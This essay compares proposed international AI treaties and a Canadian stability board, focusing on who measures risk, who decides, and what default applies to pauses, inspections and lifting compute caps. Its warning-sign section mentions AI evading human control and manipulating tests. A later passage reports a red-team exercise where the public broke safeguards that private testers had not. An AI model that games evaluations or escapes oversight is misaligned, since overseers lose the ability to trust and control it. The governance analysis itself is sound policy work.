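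*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that would pause a model's development if government AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much stricter draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting progress towards AI far more capable than people. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs and on the brakes that would follow. Canada's government wants an international "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release.

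| Proposal | Who measures | Who decides | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | The institutes judge the risk, and states enforce any pause | The recommendations give no rule |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body and inspectors from the United States and China | The United States and China, each with a veto | The largest training runs stay banned, but new restrictions fail |
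| Wagman | Independent evaluators inside companies could supply part of the evidence | States choose the signs and brakes beforehand | It depends on whose reading of the signs counts |
| Technology stability board | The board | Still to be settled | Still to be settled |

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend combines an automatic trigger with a discretionary one. A developer that passed a compute threshold would face audits, and the institutes would then judge the results. The wording leaves it unclear whether development stops or continues by default while the institutes are unsure. It says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that development stops, but also that states should ensure a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that it continues.

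The difference would matter whenever the institutes disagreed. If the British institute found an American model too dangerous and the American institute did not, the model would have to stop under one reading but could continue under the other. A presumptive rule could settle such disagreements by letting any institute's finding start a 30-day pause, which two thirds of the other institutes could vote to lift early. The developer's home institute should probably not vote, for the same reason that a state under suspicion can't vote on a chemical weapons inspection.

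States would first have to agree on the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. They would let the institutes set the threshold and revise it.

### A treaty with two vetoes

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is below what some existing models used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones don't. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The effect of a disagreement between the two countries depends on the step.

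| Step | What it takes | If the two governments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a run above 10^24 FLOP | Nothing, since the ban is already in the text | The run stays banned |
| Start a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector | The run doesn't start |
| Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | An order from the technical body, which either government can veto | The run continues |
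| Lower the limits in an emergency | An order from the technical body's head, then approval by both governments within 30 days | The old limits return |
| Inspect a suspect site | Approval by both governments | There is no inspection |

The defaults are cautious before training starts and permissive afterwards. The United States could stop a medium-sized Chinese training run from starting by having its inspector refuse to sign. Once the run had started, though, China could veto an order to pause it, even if monitoring had found something alarming. It would make more sense to let the pause stand unless both governments voted to lift it.

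Like any compute limit, this one would become less effective as training methods improved. The draft bans research into better methods, which should slow that loss of effectiveness. But if some of this research continued in secret, the limits would have to be lowered to remain effective, and either government could block the reduction.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed the default. Stopping a chemical inspection takes 31 votes, and the accused state cannot vote. Under the MIRI draft, a single vote can stop an inspection, and the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites.

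One practical argument for this is that neither country is likely to join an agreement that lets others send inspectors into its data centres against its will, and an agreement without either of them would achieve little. The draft also lets both governments gather intelligence independently and gives them everything the technical body learns. But a government that has evidence of cheating and can't get an inspection may turn to what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The council would review these afterwards. It would be safer if inspections were easier to start than attacks. The draft already caps inspections at 20 a year in each country, so it could let every request under that cap go ahead unless both governments rejected it.

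Like the WTO, the treaty is also vulnerable to deadlock over appointments. Both governments must agree on the technical body's head, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. The article on the body's structure has no provision for what happens if they can't agree on a successor. A vacancy would be serious because only the head can lower the limits in an emergency. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the technical body might also evaluate new models' capabilities, which would make the body more useful but a vacancy more damaging.

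### Warning signs and a stability board

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard and a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, assumes that the two governments will not trust each other. Both would lose if AI evaded human control or helped someone cause a biological catastrophe, so they could agree on when to slow or pause development without agreeing on much else. Warning signs could include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in the use of chips. If these signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause.

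The American and Chinese governments would do well to negotiate brakes on AI development early, while neither knows whose companies will need them first. Once a model from either country sets off a warning, one government will want to read the trigger narrowly and the other broadly. Words such as "rapid" and "unusual" allow both readings, and companies hold most of the data, so a nominally automatic trigger would be discretionary in practice. To make it work as intended, the two governments would need to set a numerical threshold for each warning sign or let a third party decide when the sign has appeared.

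Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and expensive enough, that complying is the rational choice. This is more realistic than requiring certainty, but some escalations would then rest on incomplete evidence, so the default would matter even more.

Canada's board is at an earlier stage. Evan Solomon, its AI minister, discussed it with other G7 governments on 22 September, and Prime Minister Mark Carney had compared it to the Financial Stability Board, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). By 3 December, Solomon was saying something had to be set up very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

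The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation. It decides by consensus, and its recommendations are not binding. An AI board with the same rules could not halt a model, and a single government might be able to block an unwelcome finding about one of its own companies.

An AI board could copy one practice of the Financial Stability Board, which each year publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, based largely on a formula. National regulators then require those banks to hold extra capital. The AI board could publish test results under a method that its members had approved in advance, and each country could pass a law attaching duties to those results. Obligations on a particular model could then escalate without an international vote. But a country could decline to pass the law. If the United States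 declined, its companies would face the duties only when selling their models in countries that had passed one.

### Lifting the limits

Governments are unlikely to accept strict limits on AI without knowing how those limits might end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them names a condition that would show its purpose had been achieved and end the treaty. Their provisions for ending obligations mostly cover states that want to leave early.

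Finke considers a cap on training compute that NATO's members and China have agreed to, and grades the possible conditions for raising it on accuracy and verifiability. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, and verifiability is how easily everyone can tell whether it has been met.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
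| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| A state declares that extraordinary events justify leaving | Low | Low | High |
| AI has caused no incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global project has taken over AI development | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium |

No condition is both highly accurate and easy to verify. A date is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety. An incident-free record is more relevant, but it covers only models the cap allows, so it is weak evidence about the more powerful models that would follow. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose.

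Progress in safety is the most relevant condition and the easiest to dispute. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without finding a method that produced harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the treaty had accepted the private test as proof, the cap would have risen just before the safeguards failed.

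Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions until later. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so the notice period should give the other parties time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

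This plan has a weak default. The parties may also fail to agree on an extension, and the agreement would then presumably end after five years with no conditions met. If an extension required the consent of all 33 governments (NATO's 32 members and China), one that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposal and wait. Companies that expected this would spend the last year preparing to train much larger models. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of states might be enough, which would make a single holdout less powerful.

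The MIRI draft has the opposite default: its limits stay in place until both the United States and China agree to raise them. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for several years of success in solving safety problems, broad expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a global development project under international monitoring. Either government could block an increase for decades after the limits had stopped being useful. A government that saw no prospect of the limits being raised might leave the agreement, which would be worse than a modest increase in the cap.

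Ending the limits too early is probably more dangerous than ending them too late. Keeping a cap for an unnecessary year delays useful products, but the parties can correct that mistake by raising the cap. If they raise it too soon, someone may train a dangerous model and copy its weights to other countries, and no later vote can undo that. Low test scores alone are also not enough evidence to justify release.

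It therefore makes sense to use different triggers for entry and exit. A measured result could start a restriction unless a large majority of states objected, while lifting it would require a positive decision based on several kinds of evidence. In the 20-member council with a 14-vote rule for both steps, any seven states could prevent the others from blocking a restriction or lifting it. That would be a lot of power for seven states, so the treaty should require regular votes on lifting restrictions and make states that vote against lifting publish their reasons.

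The parties could also make loosening the cap less risky by raising it gradually, as Finke envisages. Two threefold increases would take a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 9 × 10^24, and outside laboratories could test the models trained at each level before the next increase. If one of those models crossed a warning threshold, the old cap could return unless the council voted within 30 days to keep the higher one. The sanctions on Iran returned under a similar rule. Governments might agree to a first increase more readily if they knew that no veto could prevent its reversal. But restoring the cap would affect only future training, so the treaty would also need a rule for restricting models already trained.
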